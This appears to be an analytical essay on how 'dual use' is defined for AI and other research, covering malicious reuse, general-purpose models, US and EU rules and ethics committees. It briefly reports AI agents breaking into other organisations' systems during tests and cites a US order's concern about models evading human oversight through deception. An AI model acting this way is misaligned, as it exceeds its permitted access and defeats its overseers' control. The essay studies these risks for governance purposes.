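| Harmful | Harmful | Malicious | Attackers spread WannaCry with EternalBlue | No |

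Four of the eight combinations involve a malicious reuser, and only one of those four is dual use. The table lists kinds of case, not how often each occurs, so the definition does not necessarily miss three-quarters of malicious reuse. Most researchers mean well, so the dual-use combination may well be the most common of the four.

A reviewer who sees an artefact before release can fill in the first two columns but not the third. The drug-discovery software and the historian's program then look alike, since both have a well-meaning developer and a harmless primary use. To tell which needs more protection, the reviewer has to estimate who might reuse each one, how easily, and with what result.

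The table excludes any artefact whose primary use is harmful. If the definition excludes only the harm from an artefact's primary use, the landlord's case is also dual use, and the table has two positive rows instead of one.

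## General-purpose models and the missing primary purpose, 2023 to 2026

To apply the malicious-reuse definition, a reviewer has to know what an artefact is mainly for. This was easy to determine for MegaSyn, which people use to look for medicines, and for EternalBlue, which people use to break into computers, but it is much harder for a general-purpose model such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The EU AI Act's definition, reproduced in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, describes a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. People use such a model to write essays, translate letters, debug programs and plan holidays. If none of these is its primary use, it is unclear what would make any other use secondary.

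### Why the distinction breaks down

Suppose the secret police use a chatbot instead of the historian's stylometry program. They paste in an anonymous blog and their suspects' signed writings and ask who wrote the blog. If the chatbot's primary use is answering questions, the police are using it as intended, and so is everyone else. If its primary use is whatever people do with it most often, perhaps drafting emails, then almost everything else is secondary, including harmless uses such as answering a child's question about dinosaurs.

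In some cases, the lack of a primary purpose hardly matters. A thief who uses a model to write phishing messages is deliberately harming people with something that nobody built for theft, and few people would want to know the model's primary use before calling this malicious reuse.

The missing primary purpose matters more when the user could have commissioned a special tool. If a ministry orders a program to unmask dissidents, Kaffee and colleagues don't count the case as dual use, because the harmful use is the program's primary one. If the ministry does the same job with a general-purpose model, the case looks like dual use, because the developer meant no harm and unmasking dissidents is one of thousands of uses. The dissidents go to prison in both cases, and the classification differs only because the ministry bought a general product.

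Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, cites an OpenAI report on accounts that the company attributed to China and banned in February 2025. Their users had ChatGPT translate announcements of protests and debug code for a tool that would search social media for human rights demonstrations and pass the findings to the Chinese authorities.

The definition excludes the monitoring tool because its primary use was harmful. ChatGPT had no harmful primary use, but debugging and translating are among the most ordinary things people do with it. Whether the users put it to a secondary use depends on whether "use" means the activity, which was routine, or the goal, which was surveillance. The same question could arise about the historian's program, since the police would run the same comparison of styles. But that program was written for a specific goal, dating old texts, which a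 reviewer could compare with the goal of the police, and a chatbot has no such goal.

Hussain also cites a reported campaign in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into Mexican government systems and steal data on more than 100 million people. This is an easier case because people use Claude Code mainly to write software, not to steal government data. Hussain cautions that the extent of the model's role remains unclear. The number of people affected does not show how much of the theft the attackers could have managed without the model.

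### Taking the developer's word for it

One way to restore the distinction is to treat a use as primary if the developer listed it and as secondary if not. The checklist by Kaffee and colleagues already starts with the intended use. A reviewer can look up the listed uses and check whether the developer wrote them down before or after the disputed use.

But a developer may not have had a use in mind. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, point out that nobody designs generative models for a specific purpose. They mention that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, admitted to building a business around a powerful technology without starting from a problem it would solve. A list of uses that a company draws up afterwards is better evidence about its customers than about why it made the model.

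The list is also likely to be vague. "Help with writing, analysis and programming" covers the request from the secret police. A more precise list would exclude that request, but the developer could change the list at any time. If a company that wanted police contracts added "public security investigations", unmasking the blogger would change from a secondary use to a primary one, even though the model had stayed the same.

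A list of forbidden uses works better. A company that runs a model on its own servers can prohibit fraud and surveillance and close the accounts of people who break the rules, as OpenAI did. Such rules are a reasonable basis for enforcement but a poor basis for a definition of misuse, because the same act would be misuse with one company's model and permitted with another's. A pupil who broke a rule about homework would also be misusing the model, even without malice. The rules are harder to enforce once people have downloaded a model and run it themselves.

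### Judging each capability separately

A reviewer could instead treat the model as a collection of capabilities, such as translating, designing proteins or finding flaws in software, and ask what each is good for and how someone could abuse it. Each capability, unlike the whole model, is narrow enough to have a purpose. This approach would have helped with the banned accounts, because a reviewer who looked at "writing code that monitors social media" would have noticed a danger that isn't apparent from the word "debugging".

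However, developers do not choose all of a model's capabilities. Grinbaum and Adomaitis note that some risks arise during training without the designers intending them, and they worry most about misuses that nobody has foreseen. *Double-edged tech*, a policy brief from the Centre for Future Generations, points out that dual-use frameworks work by identifying specific uses of a technology, which is difficult when it is hard even to test for everything a model can do. Some dangerous capabilities may appear only after testing.

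According to the brief, it is also unclear whether the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons or an AI regulator should act first when a model can help with chemistry, biology and hacking. The organisation is responsible for preventing the spread of chemical weapons, including those developed with AI, but it may lack the expertise to assess such a model.

For some capabilities, harmless and harmful use are also nearly the same activity. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had been looking for weaknesses deliberately, because cryptographers come to trust a system when many people have tried to break it and failed. Finding a weakness is therefore a legitimate use of this capability,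 and arguably the main one. A criminal would need the same mathematics, and the defender's advantage comes from finding the weakness first and having time to replace the system.

The companies acted on misuse potential alone, since dual use as an event had not happened. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact timing of their discoveries. In their statement, they mentioned no misuse and described the findings as no immediate threat to the public.

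Keeping the methods secret gives people time to adopt newer standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies brought forward their own move to these standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. They also acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are doing research. Under Douglas's approach, how much harm publication would add depends on how soon somebody else would make the same discovery. Outsiders cannot estimate that timing well without knowing when and how the two companies made theirs.

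Both the method and the model again need protection. Hiding the method would achieve little if a stranger could ask a similar model to find it again, so Anthropic and OpenAI are also adding safeguards against using their models to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A review by capability is most useful here because it can identify which requests a developer needs to watch, although it can't restore a primary use.

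### Asking how much harm is possible

The remaining option is to drop the distinction between primary and secondary uses and ask how much harm people could do with a technology. The bioethicist Koplin took roughly this approach in a 2023 article, written well before the release of ChatGPT, and argued that text-generating programs are a dual-use technology.

Koplin described three threats: people could produce fake news in bulk, invent posts and reviews to make an opinion or a product look popular, or carelessly fill the internet with unreliable text. In one test, GPT-3 produced a warning that a mixture of cranberry juice and grape juice was a potent poison. The malicious-reuse definition would exclude the third threat because careless users mean no harm. Koplin included it because he drew on Seumas Miller's account of dual use, which covers culpable negligence as well as malice.

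Koplin argued that the amount of harm matters, not the mechanism, in response to the objection that fake reviews are far less dangerous than nuclear weapons or smallpox. He thought large-scale disinformation could damage democracy by preventing people from making informed decisions. Like Resnik, he wanted a term that was neither too narrow nor too broad.

The reply works as a point about definitions, but his evidence concerned something narrower than effects on democracy. In one experiment he cited, readers rated machine-written propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. This shows that the text could be convincing, but not how many people would change their votes. A definition based on the amount of harm needs some estimate of that kind.

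#### The kitchen knife

Grinbaum and Adomaitis cite Koplin for the widest sense of dual use, which covers technologies that people could use for good or bad purposes. They object that this would include the kitchen knife, a necessary tool that is also used in at least half of knife crimes. They say it would be strange to hold the manufacturer responsible. They suggest requiring "a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm" through malevolent or negligent use.

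This is a little unfair to Koplin, who added that the term applies especially where bad uses could be disastrous. His account is close to theirs. Both include negligence and depend on the size of the harm, and neither requires a primary use.

It is less clear how to measure the size of the harm. Suppose a thousand people each stab one victim with a kitchen knife, and one fraudster uses a language model to cheat a thousand people. The total number of victims is the same for the knife and the model, so it cannot explain why only the model should count as dual use. Counting victims per act doesn't work either, because each message the fraudster sends has one victim, just as each stabbing does.

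A better measure is how much harm one person could do with the artefact. A man with a knife can attack a few people before somebody stops him, whereas the fraudster can automate the whole scheme, so this measure includes the fraud but not the stabbings. But it would also exclude the secret police who use a chatbot to unmask one blogger, unless they did the same to many others. Miller's preferred definition had the same gap.

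The word "demonstrable" also limits the category to what people have shown so far. In a brief from around mid-2024, the Centre for Future Generations found limited evidence that models at the time made dual-use risks significantly worse. The cryptographic findings of December 2026 are much stronger evidence for one kind of risk, so a model's status could change as testers learn what it can do.

#### Seven categories from biology

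For a more detailed test, Grinbaum and Adomaitis turn to dual use research of concern (DURC). They argue that nothing in the American criterion for DURC prevents its use for AI. They attribute this criterion to the Fink report, but the biosecurity board wrote it later. They then adapt the board's seven kinds of worrying result to language models. The table gives shortened versions of both lists.

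| | In biology: research that | For language models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | makes an agent or toxin more harmful | People can produce persuasive disinformation, deepfakes and stronger cyberattacks |
| 2 | disrupts immunity without clinical or agricultural justification | Models outpace fact-checking, watermarks and moderation, and insert errors that are hard to detect |
| 3 | makes an agent resist treatment or evade detection | Models behave in unpredictable or undetectable ways, without robust means of control |
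| 4 | makes an agent more stable or easier to spread | People can disguise malicious code or intent, and harmful text appears faster than anyone can control |
| 5 | changes the range of hosts | Lower costs let more people misuse models |
| 6 | makes a host population more susceptible | People come to depend on AI-generated content and lose trust in their sources |
| 7 | creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | New abilities lead to new kinds of harm, or people apply known attacks in new ways |

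Category 5 separates some projects from others, as a reviewer would want. In 2023, researchers at Stanford published a method for making Alpaca, a capable model they described as small and cheap to reproduce. The project fits the category because many more people could then build such a model. A far more powerful model that a company keeps on its own servers might not fit, since hardly anyone could afford to copy it.

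But the adapted category concerns who can carry out an attack, whereas the range of hosts in biology concerns who can fall ill. Lower costs also help a village school as much as a fraudster, so the category would catch most research on making models efficient. A reviewer would still have to ask what people could do with the cheaper model, and that question fits better under category 1.

Category 6 is less selective, because any successful model would meet it. If a free program that translates between Estonian and English is good, people will rely on it, and an error or a deliberate distortion will then do more damage. A bad program that nobody uses would fall outside the category. The biological version, by contrast, covers a particular result, such as an experiment that leaves animals more vulnerable to a disease.

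The board created DURC to pick out a small group of projects, but the categories adapted for AI don't narrow the field in this way. Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude from these categories that research on language models and generative AI as a whole can count as DURC. They stress that this would not mean prohibiting the research, and they value the label partly for its symbolic effect on politicians and the public.

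They acknowledge a practical obstacle, which is that DURC rules in biology rely largely on the government's power over research funding, while the main AI developers have private money. Some of their recommendations would work without the label. They want developers to use standard tests for deliberate abuse, have independent people look for unintended harm, and publish the results alongside the model. Testing for the two separately keeps deliberate abuse distinct from unintended harm, a distinction that their definition blurs.

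### The "dual-use foundation model"

The US government adopted the term for AI in October 2023, in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order, signed by President Biden, defines a "dual-use foundation model" as an AI model that:

- has learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means learning from the data without labels that people have added;
- has tens of billions of parameters or more;
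- suits many different kinds of work;
- performs very well, or would do so after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The definition combines a test of size with a test of capability. It gives three examples of dangerous capabilities: making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting flaws automatically; and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

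The order's definition does not depend on anyone's intent. A model that a government built to attack its enemies would meet the definition if it was large, general and capable enough, but Kaffee and colleagues would exclude it. The order also does not distinguish between primary and secondary uses. One of its conditions is that a model has a wide range of applications, the same property that causes so much trouble for the malicious-reuse definition.

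A model falls under the definition "even if" its developer gives users a version with technical safeguards against the dangerous capabilities. This is sensible for judging misuse potential, because people can sometimes get round the safeguards. It also means that a developer cannot take a model out of the category by adding safeguards, so the label describes what the model could do and does not imply that the developer is to blame.

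The size condition excludes some of the models that prompted the debate, including GPT-2 and Yannic Kilcher's GPT-4chan. It would also become less useful if developers learned to get the same performance from smaller models, a trend that Grinbaum and Adomaitis had already described. MegaSyn would fail the breadth condition, because people use it only to design molecules.

The example of evading human control departs furthest from malicious reuse. A person could use a model to evade control or oversight, but a model could also do so when no user wanted it to, and the danger would then involve no reuser. The Centre for Future Generations lists "public influence and deception" and self-replication among the order's concerns, but the definition includes neither influence on the public nor self-replication, and it refers to deception only as a means of evading control or oversight.

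*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The malicious-reuse definition excludes these incidents because no malicious reuser was involved, although the order's examples of cyberattacks and loss of control are both relevant.

### What the rules use in late 2026

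The "dual-use foundation model" is no longer a category in US policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025. In June 2026 he signed the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which introduced the term "covered frontier model".

The order does not define this term. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models pass the threshold. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licences.

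Only one of the three dangers from 2023 remains in the test. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would apparently not be covered. The test no longer includes a parameter count, so it doesn't exclude capable models for being small. According to the Congressional Research Service, the new category treats advanced AI as a potential dual-use tool, comparable to sensors, lasers and avionics, which have both civilian and military applications. This concept of dual use is therefore closer to that of export control than to that of research ethics.

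Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that the White House finished the voluntary framework in August 2026. 高 adds that the threshold is secret and that the government would exclude models whose weights anyone can download, at least for now. This is an odd gap if the concern is misuse, because a developer cannot cut off someone who runs the model on their own computer.

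Outsiders also cannot easily check how the category works. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the government had not published the framework by 10 September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University whom 高 quotes, similarly doubted that a company could refuse to cooperate once the White House saw a risk to national security.

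In the same summer, the US government applied export controls to two general-purpose models. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the government had ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive* (2026).

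The directive excluded users by nationality, regardless of what they wanted to do. It therefore excluded a Canadian hospital's programmer along with a foreign spy, but did not address an American criminal. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a customer with employees in Canada went to court, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers. The law firm warned that if officials now treat the models themselves as controlled technology, the precedent could affect far more than one or two developers.

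The European Union covers general-purpose AI and dual use in separate laws. Its AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" by the range of tasks it can perform, and the Centre for Future Generations notes that the Act does not describe AI models as "dual-use". That term belongs to the export law, Regulation 2021/821, where it still means having both civil and military uses.

It is uncertain how the export law would apply to a chatbot. The regulation covers some software, but the Centre for Future Generations points out that it exempts software "generally available to the public". That exemption makes sense for a spreadsheet program, since an export licence achieves little when anyone can already get the product. But making a general-purpose model widely available also increases the number of people who could misuse it.

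## Whether intent should decide what counts, 2018 to 2026

The American order of 2023 and the EU's export law classify technology mainly by what people can do with it. Kaffee and colleagues count a case as dual use only if the developer meant no harm and the reuser acted maliciously. Ethicists and social scientists disagree about whether intentions should matter this much, and one group has proposed replacing the label "dual use" with a list of harmful uses.

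### A list of harmful uses

Mahfoud, Aicardi and colleagues made that proposal in Issues in Science and Technology's *The Limits of Dual Use* (2018). They were writing about neuroscience, including the EU-funded Human Brain Project, and thought the line between civil and military work had become too blurred to guide anyone. Governments use soldiers for security at home, for instance, and it is hard to separate basic research in universities from projects with military funding. They asked regulators to look for specific harmful uses in four areas, and described work that could lead to each:

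- Politics, by which they meant how authorities manage people's conduct. In a 2015 experiment, researchers stimulated the front of volunteers' brains with electricity and reported less unconscious bias against outsiders. A government could try similar methods to change how people see a minority, or to manage a protest.
- Security. Advances in neuroscience and pharmacology have made it possible to incapacitate people with drugs, as Russian forces did in the Moscow theatre siege.
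- Intelligence. A helmet that shines infrared light through the skull can track blood oxygen in the brain. Its first uses were medical, but by 2006 researchers with American defence funding saw it as a possible way to detect lies.
- The military. A brain implant that lets an injured person move an artificial limb might one day let a soldier control several distant robots.

Mahfoud and colleagues also criticised rules about researchers' intentions. They pointed out that a rule like the Human Brain Project's ban on work intended for military use can hardly stop other people from using harmless research for hostile ends. This is a good argument against relying on developers' motives, but it does little to weaken the malicious-reuse definition, which already assumes that a well-meaning developer's work can be misused.

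Their list handles some cases better than that definition. If a secret police force uses the historian's stylometry program to unmask a dissident, that is a harmful political use, whether or not the officers think the arrest is justified. But the four areas mostly concern what states do, so a thief who clones a voice to rob somebody's mother fits none of them. A regulator would still have to decide which uses within an area are bad. Mahfoud and colleagues accept that many political uses, such as better campaigns against smoking, may raise few ethical concerns.

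That autumn, Issues in Science and Technology published two replies under the title *Limits of Dual Use*. In one, a professor of ethics at the University of Pennsylvania wanted to distinguish the civil-military sense of the term from the sense that contrasts good and bad uses. Treating a soldier's post-traumatic stress with a psychoactive drug is both a military use and a beneficial one. A virus as deadly as the altered mousepox could appeal to an apocalyptic cult but would be a poor weapon for an army, which could not control it after release. The professor also argued that strong institutions matter more than the novelty of a technique, because manipulation is wrong whether or not it draws on brain science.

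The other reply came from a peace researcher at the University of Bradford, who welcomed more precise terms for politics, security and intelligence. But the researcher would keep "dual use" for chemical and biological weapons, because people have used the term for so long that changing it would only confuse them.

### The object, the intention and the context

Hähnel keeps the term and tries to work out where dual use comes from. He starts with four definitions already in circulation.

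| Kind of definition | Where people use it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Loose and value-laden | Newspapers | Research for the benefit of humanity that could lead to disaster in the wrong hands |
| Narrow and neutral | Books and essays that don't analyse the term | Things that suit both civil and military use |
| Legal | The EU's export regulation | Items with both uses, including those that could help to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons |
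| Purpose-based | Much of the current literature, often without saying so | Things that people can use for a good or a bad purpose |

He considers the legal definition the most precise, but complains that officials can use it to see which items count without learning what those items have in common. The malicious-reuse definition is closest to the purpose-based one, since both require a judgement about good and bad purposes. Unlike all four, though, it requires actual reuse.

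Hähnel then distinguishes three views of what makes something dual use. His remarks on lasers, which are on the EU's control list, include an example of each.

On the "determinist" view, the potential for misuse lies in the object. Concentrating a laser's beam can make it more dangerous, whoever owns it. Nuclear materials are dangerous even before anyone malicious obtains them. A paper with sensitive results is dangerous only indirectly, for example if careless reviewers let it through and a malevolent reader acts on it. Hähnel adds a "higher-order" risk for things that can produce other dangerous things, such as a language model that somebody uses to program a more specialised AI system for a malicious purpose.

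Reviewers and software can apply this view without knowing anybody's plans. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) screened about 52,000 preprints, or papers posted before peer review, on the biology server bioRxiv. They filtered the papers by their wording and had a large language model score each paper's descriptive record on nine categories of dual use research of concern, three categories for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and five for governance. Nobody could screen preprints for malicious reuse in this way, because a paper's record does not show who will read the paper or why. But a high score shows only that the subject is worrying, and a reader might be unable to do any harm with the paper.

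Applied to trade, the determinist view leads to lists of controlled items. Hähnel objects that no list can be complete, that it is not always clear why an item is on one, and that lists don't rank items by ethical importance. If the potential for harm were enough, knives and computers would have to go on the list, which is already so long that people find it hard to use.

On the "intentionalist" view, the user's purpose decides whether something is dual use. A medical laser counts if someone uses it for security monitoring, although the laser itself has not changed. Taken alone, this view makes almost everything dual use, because a person who wants to kill can do it with an otherwise harmless object. However, Hähnel does not regard intentions as purely private. People can describe the same act, such as publishing a result, in several ways, and the reasons behind the act help to show which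 description fits. The purpose for which an object was made is also sometimes obvious, as with a hand grenade.

The "social contextualist" view concerns the relationships between the people who pass an item on and those who receive it, and the circumstances of the transfer. For example, people use a laser to detect toxic industrial hazards in peacetime and chemical weapons in a war. The device may be the same and the operator just as well-meaning, but in the war the laser has a military role.

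Hähnel favours this third view, partly because it can include the other two. It also covers who misuses an item and who is harmed, which a list of items cannot show. And it explains why the same technology does harm in one place and none in another, where researchers, ethics committees and politicians act responsibly. After a misuse, investigators can then look for the institution that failed. Evans made a related point in 2015, objecting that the usual practice of multiplying the size of a harm by its likelihood neglects the social side of how people use science.

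The stylometry program shows why this view is attractive. A university archive can lend the program to historians with little danger, but the same loan would be alarming from the archive of a ministry that jails its critics, even if every historian there is honest.

But Hähnel still relies on intent. In summing up the third view, he writes that a thing can become dual use only if it is suited to both good and bad ends and someone it was not meant for "intends to misuse the good". A committee that adopted his view would therefore have to find out, or guess, what that user intends.

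The malicious-reuse definition is mainly intentionalist, but it includes elements of the other two views. It takes account of the object by requiring a harmless primary use, and of the context by measuring harm from the perspective of the affected groups. The main difference from Hähnel's position is that Kaffee and colleagues exclude anything its developer made with harmful intent, whereas Hähnel thinks dual use can also arise when a malevolent researcher works with well-meaning outsiders.

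### What a definition without malice takes in

In his survey of text generation researchers, van Miltenburg chose Hovy and Spruit's definition, which covers unintended consequences that harm people, over the malicious-reuse definition, which he noted was narrower. His 23 respondents reported a wide range of harms. The table sorts most of them under each definition. The last column is not in his paper.

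| Reported harm | Broader definition | Malicious-reuse definition |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and other scams | Included | Included |
| Impersonating people without their consent | Included | Included if the impersonator means harm |
| False news | Included | Included if somebody spreads it to do harm |
| Texts that persuade people to behave in undesirable ways | Included | Included if the persuader acts maliciously |
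| Essays that students did not write themselves | Included | Probably excluded |
| Loss of work for writers and other creative people | Included | Probably excluded |
| Masses of web pages that bury useful information | Included | Probably excluded |
| Wrong or biased answers that people trust | Included | Excluded |
| Less contact between people, such as patients and doctors | Included | Excluded |
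| Less varied language and neglect of minority languages | Included | Excluded |
| Energy and water use | Included | Excluded |

The survey lists worries but cannot show how common each one is. Van Miltenburg deliberately gave no overall counts, and he sometimes had to infer what a respondent might have meant by a short answer.

The entries marked "probably excluded" show a weakness in the word "malicious". A phishing fraudster wants money, so phishing counts as malicious only if the word means knowingly harming people. But a publisher who replaces an illustrator with a program to save money also knows that somebody will lose income. Most people would condemn the fraudster but disagree about the publisher, because fraud is wrong in itself and replacing a worker may not be. A reviewer who applies the malicious-reuse definition therefore judges the act as well as the state of mind behind it.

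Van Miltenburg left two answers out of his category. He thought that training a model on copyrighted texts without permission was a possible cause of dual-use problems, and so was not itself an unintended consequence. He also excluded the poor pay and mental strain of crowdworkers, the people who rate the output of language models during training. He argued that developers can clearly treat these workers better, and that calling the problem dual use "would reduce our responsibility" for it.

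That is a good reason, but it also counts against his broad definition. Developers have some control over how much electricity their models use and which languages they support. If the label makes the treatment of crowdworkers look like someone else's responsibility, it could do the same for energy use, which he included.

#### Hammers and toasters

The respondent who compared the survey's question to asking about the dangers of a hammer thought the question had no sensible limit. Another accepted that people could misuse text generation but did not see what was special about it. The objection is also common outside computing. *Google "Toaster Laser"*, a reply in Issues in Science and Technology to an article on research security, says that even a toaster can have a military application and asks how anyone could regulate technology if all of it is dual use. *A Framework for Reviewing Dual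 Use Research* (2021) accepts that almost all research could seem to have dual-use potential, because its harms are hard to predict.

The malicious-reuse definition offers a partial answer, because under it a hammer involves no dual use until someone attacks a person with it. But this does not help a reviewer who must decide in advance which of a hundred new programs to examine more closely.

### Harm without a villain

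Williams-Jones objects to starting from researchers' intentions and argues that harm can build up even if nobody involved is malicious. One of his examples is governments' use of digital contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers built the tools to protect public health, but people then worried about long-term surveillance and secondary uses of the data. A health ministry might keep the records for another year in case the disease returned, and another department might then ask to use them in searches for missing persons. Each decision could seem reasonable, but the result would be a record of where people had been.

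He would therefore ask who can notice a risk and whether they can do anything about it. Researchers decide how to design a study and share its data. Funders decide what to reward, while governments often regulate a technology only after it has begun to spread.

Williams-Jones also thinks people misuse the term "dual use". Some use it to accuse researchers of recklessness, which discourages colleagues from talking about risks. Others use it to justify broad restrictions without careful analysis. Kaffee and colleagues' definition partly addresses the first problem because it presumes that the developer meant no harm. A researcher might find it easier to discuss what a secret police force could do with a program than to answer a charge of having made something dangerous.

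*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) takes a similar view in its study of drone swarms that help human teams respond to disasters. Longo considers it too narrow to ask only whether somebody could turn a life-saving technology into a weapon, because data, methods and even categories can move from one field to another. Software that finds vulnerable people after a flood might later pick out "suspicious" people in a crowd, and a flood-mapping system might support border surveillance. He therefore wants reviewers to consider where a technology could foreseeably be used, as well as its declared purpose.

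In the border case, the malicious-reuse definition would probably not apply if the guards sincerely believed they were enforcing a just law. A migrant they caught with the help of a rescue system might still see that use as a betrayal of the system's purpose. Longo can include the case because his account does not require malice. But he presents such shifts as possibilities, not predictions, and his review does not measure how often they happen. If every movement of an idea between fields counted as dual use, the term would cover much ordinary scientific exchange.

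Longo's own project shows another difficulty with looking for secondary uses. It develops drone swarms for both soldiers and emergency services, so military use is one of its primary uses. The project is dual use in the civil-military sense from the start, but an army flying the drones as planned would not alone make it dual use under the malicious-reuse definition.

#### Robots in Ukraine and elsewhere

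For robotics, Righetti and Boulanin adopt a definition that depends on the developer's intent but not on the reuser's. A technology is dual use if it has a primary purpose that is good, "or at least not bad", and a potentially harmful secondary use that its developers did not intend. Forge opened his note on the definition with almost the same description, but he called the secondary use "bad". Their definition is broader, because a use can be potentially harmful without being bad.

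One of their examples is Betaflight, open-source software for controlling small drones, which Ukrainian manufacturers now use in drones that destroy themselves on hitting a target. Another is the Islamic State's use of commercial drones and open-source software for attacks in the Middle East. Both cases fit their definition, because the weapons are harmful and the software's developers presumably had not planned them. Only the Islamic State's use clearly fits the malicious-reuse definition. Someone who thinks Ukraine is defending itself justly would not call its engineers malicious, and Righetti and Boulanin agree that military use is not necessarily misuse.

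But a roboticist about to publish navigation software faces much the same question in both cases, because armies and terrorists can both download it. A definition that doesn't require malice covers that risk and leaves the argument about who is fighting justly for later.

Other writers combine several senses of "dual use". In *Creative Uses of IT*, Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) discuss both how to prevent the misuse of information technology and the technology's growing importance to civil and military infrastructure, so readers have to notice which sense a given passage uses.

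### What an ethics committee can assess

After the bird flu dispute, the German Research Foundation and the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, encouraged research institutions to set up committees for the ethics of security-relevant research. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), in *What is security-relevant research?*, defines research as security-relevant if it could produce knowledge, products or technologies that third parties can misuse to harm "human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence". Such research is "of concern" if the misuse can be immediate and the potential damage is significant.

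This covers far more than weapons. A dissident could lose their freedom because of the historian's stylometry program, and a fraud victim could lose their property because of a voice-cloning program. The word "misuse" implies that somebody does wrong, but a committee doesn't have to identify that person, prove malice or establish that the developer is innocent.

Between 2022 and 2024, a German project called DUMFE brought researchers and experts together to work out how committees should handle such cases. Heinrichs and Ergin Aslan, in *Klausurwoche Dual Use und Missbrauch von Forschungsergebnissen (DUMFE)*, report that the participants began with weapons of mass destruction from microbiology as their model, but found it too narrow after comparing it with encryption algorithms, drones and findings in psychology. They supported the German definition for many purposes but also wanted to collect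 alternatives for different institutions.

The project led to a guideline for committees. The participants chose a procedure that committees in any discipline could follow, because the right safeguards differ from one research project to another. *Guideline on dual use and misuse of research* (Heinrichs, Ergin Aslan and colleagues, 2025) covers definitions, examples, legal and ethical issues and governance options, and identifies decisions that each institution has to make for itself. The Joint Committee (2020) of the two German organisations had also declined to set general ethical criteria or "red lines".

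The German Ethics Council had suggested a precautionary approach because the risks of misuse are so hard to quantify, but Heinrichs and Ergin Aslan note that there was no procedure or set of criteria for telling misuse from a mere change of purpose. It would be a change of purpose for a publisher to use the historian's program to look for plagiarism, and misuse for a secret police force to use it to find a blogger. Malice seems to separate the two, so an intent test could fill the gap, but the committee would have to apply it before either the publisher or the police had downloaded the program.

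A committee can assess other things at that point, such as what the project will produce, how easily an outsider could use the result, how serious the damage might be and which safeguards the researchers have planned. In *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, Brenneis (2025) wants AI researchers to begin this work early, because AI is difficult to govern later. He recommends risk assessments, checklists and pre-registration, which means recording a research plan before carrying it out. He also argues for ethics committees with procedures adapted to AI, and compares them with those that review medical research.

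Committees often depend on researchers to assess how their work could be misused. Heinrichs and Ergin Aslan (2024), in *Agent regret and the moral responsibility for the misuse of research results*, discuss committees that hand part of their responsibility back to researchers by requiring a risk assessment or a plan for reducing the risk. Researchers may find this unsatisfactory, but they are usually the best available source on how someone could misuse their work, and the requirement makes them at least try to take responsibility. If they predict and reduce the risks with due diligence and someone misuses the work anyway, they are left only with "agent regret", the regret of a person whose act led to harm through no fault of their own.

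This changes the standard for developers from their intent to their diligence in looking for possible misuse. A committee can check diligence because it produces a written assessment.

### The case for an intent test

A definition that requires malice keeps the category manageable. Van Miltenburg's respondents used the same label for phishing and the loss of minority languages, and no single review form, training course or expert could probably deal with both. If the definition required malice, reviewers could concentrate on fraud, persecution and deliberate deception, and leave energy use to data centre specialists.

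German experience suggests that a test of misuse potential can be manageable too. According to the science news service idw, the German committees discussed 124 reported cases from 2016 to 2023, an average of fewer than 16 a year, and rejected only nine outright. Work of concern remained rare. The numbers may be low partly because some researchers did not recognise or report a risk. Still, they are some evidence that committees can limit their workload by looking for serious and immediate damage, without having to establish malice.

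An intent test also identifies a wrongdoer. A prosecutor can charge a fraudster, and a company can close the account of a police unit that monitors protests, but nobody can take similar action against a gradual loss of variety in written English. Williams-Jones would reply that focusing on one culprit distracts people from the funders, managers and officials who made the misuse possible. That is a real danger, but people can blame the secret police for an arrest without excusing the contractor who sold them the software.

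The most persuasive argument for requiring malicious intent is that it prevents developers from excusing their own failures as other people's misuse. Suppose a company sells a program that screens job applicants and gives lower scores to speakers of a certain dialect. If "dual use" covers every harmful result of a useful technology, the company can present the bias as a general risk of innovation, or suggest that employers used the program badly. If the term requires malice, the company has to name a malicious employer before it can call the bias dual use. When there isn't one, the fault lies with the program and the people who tested it.

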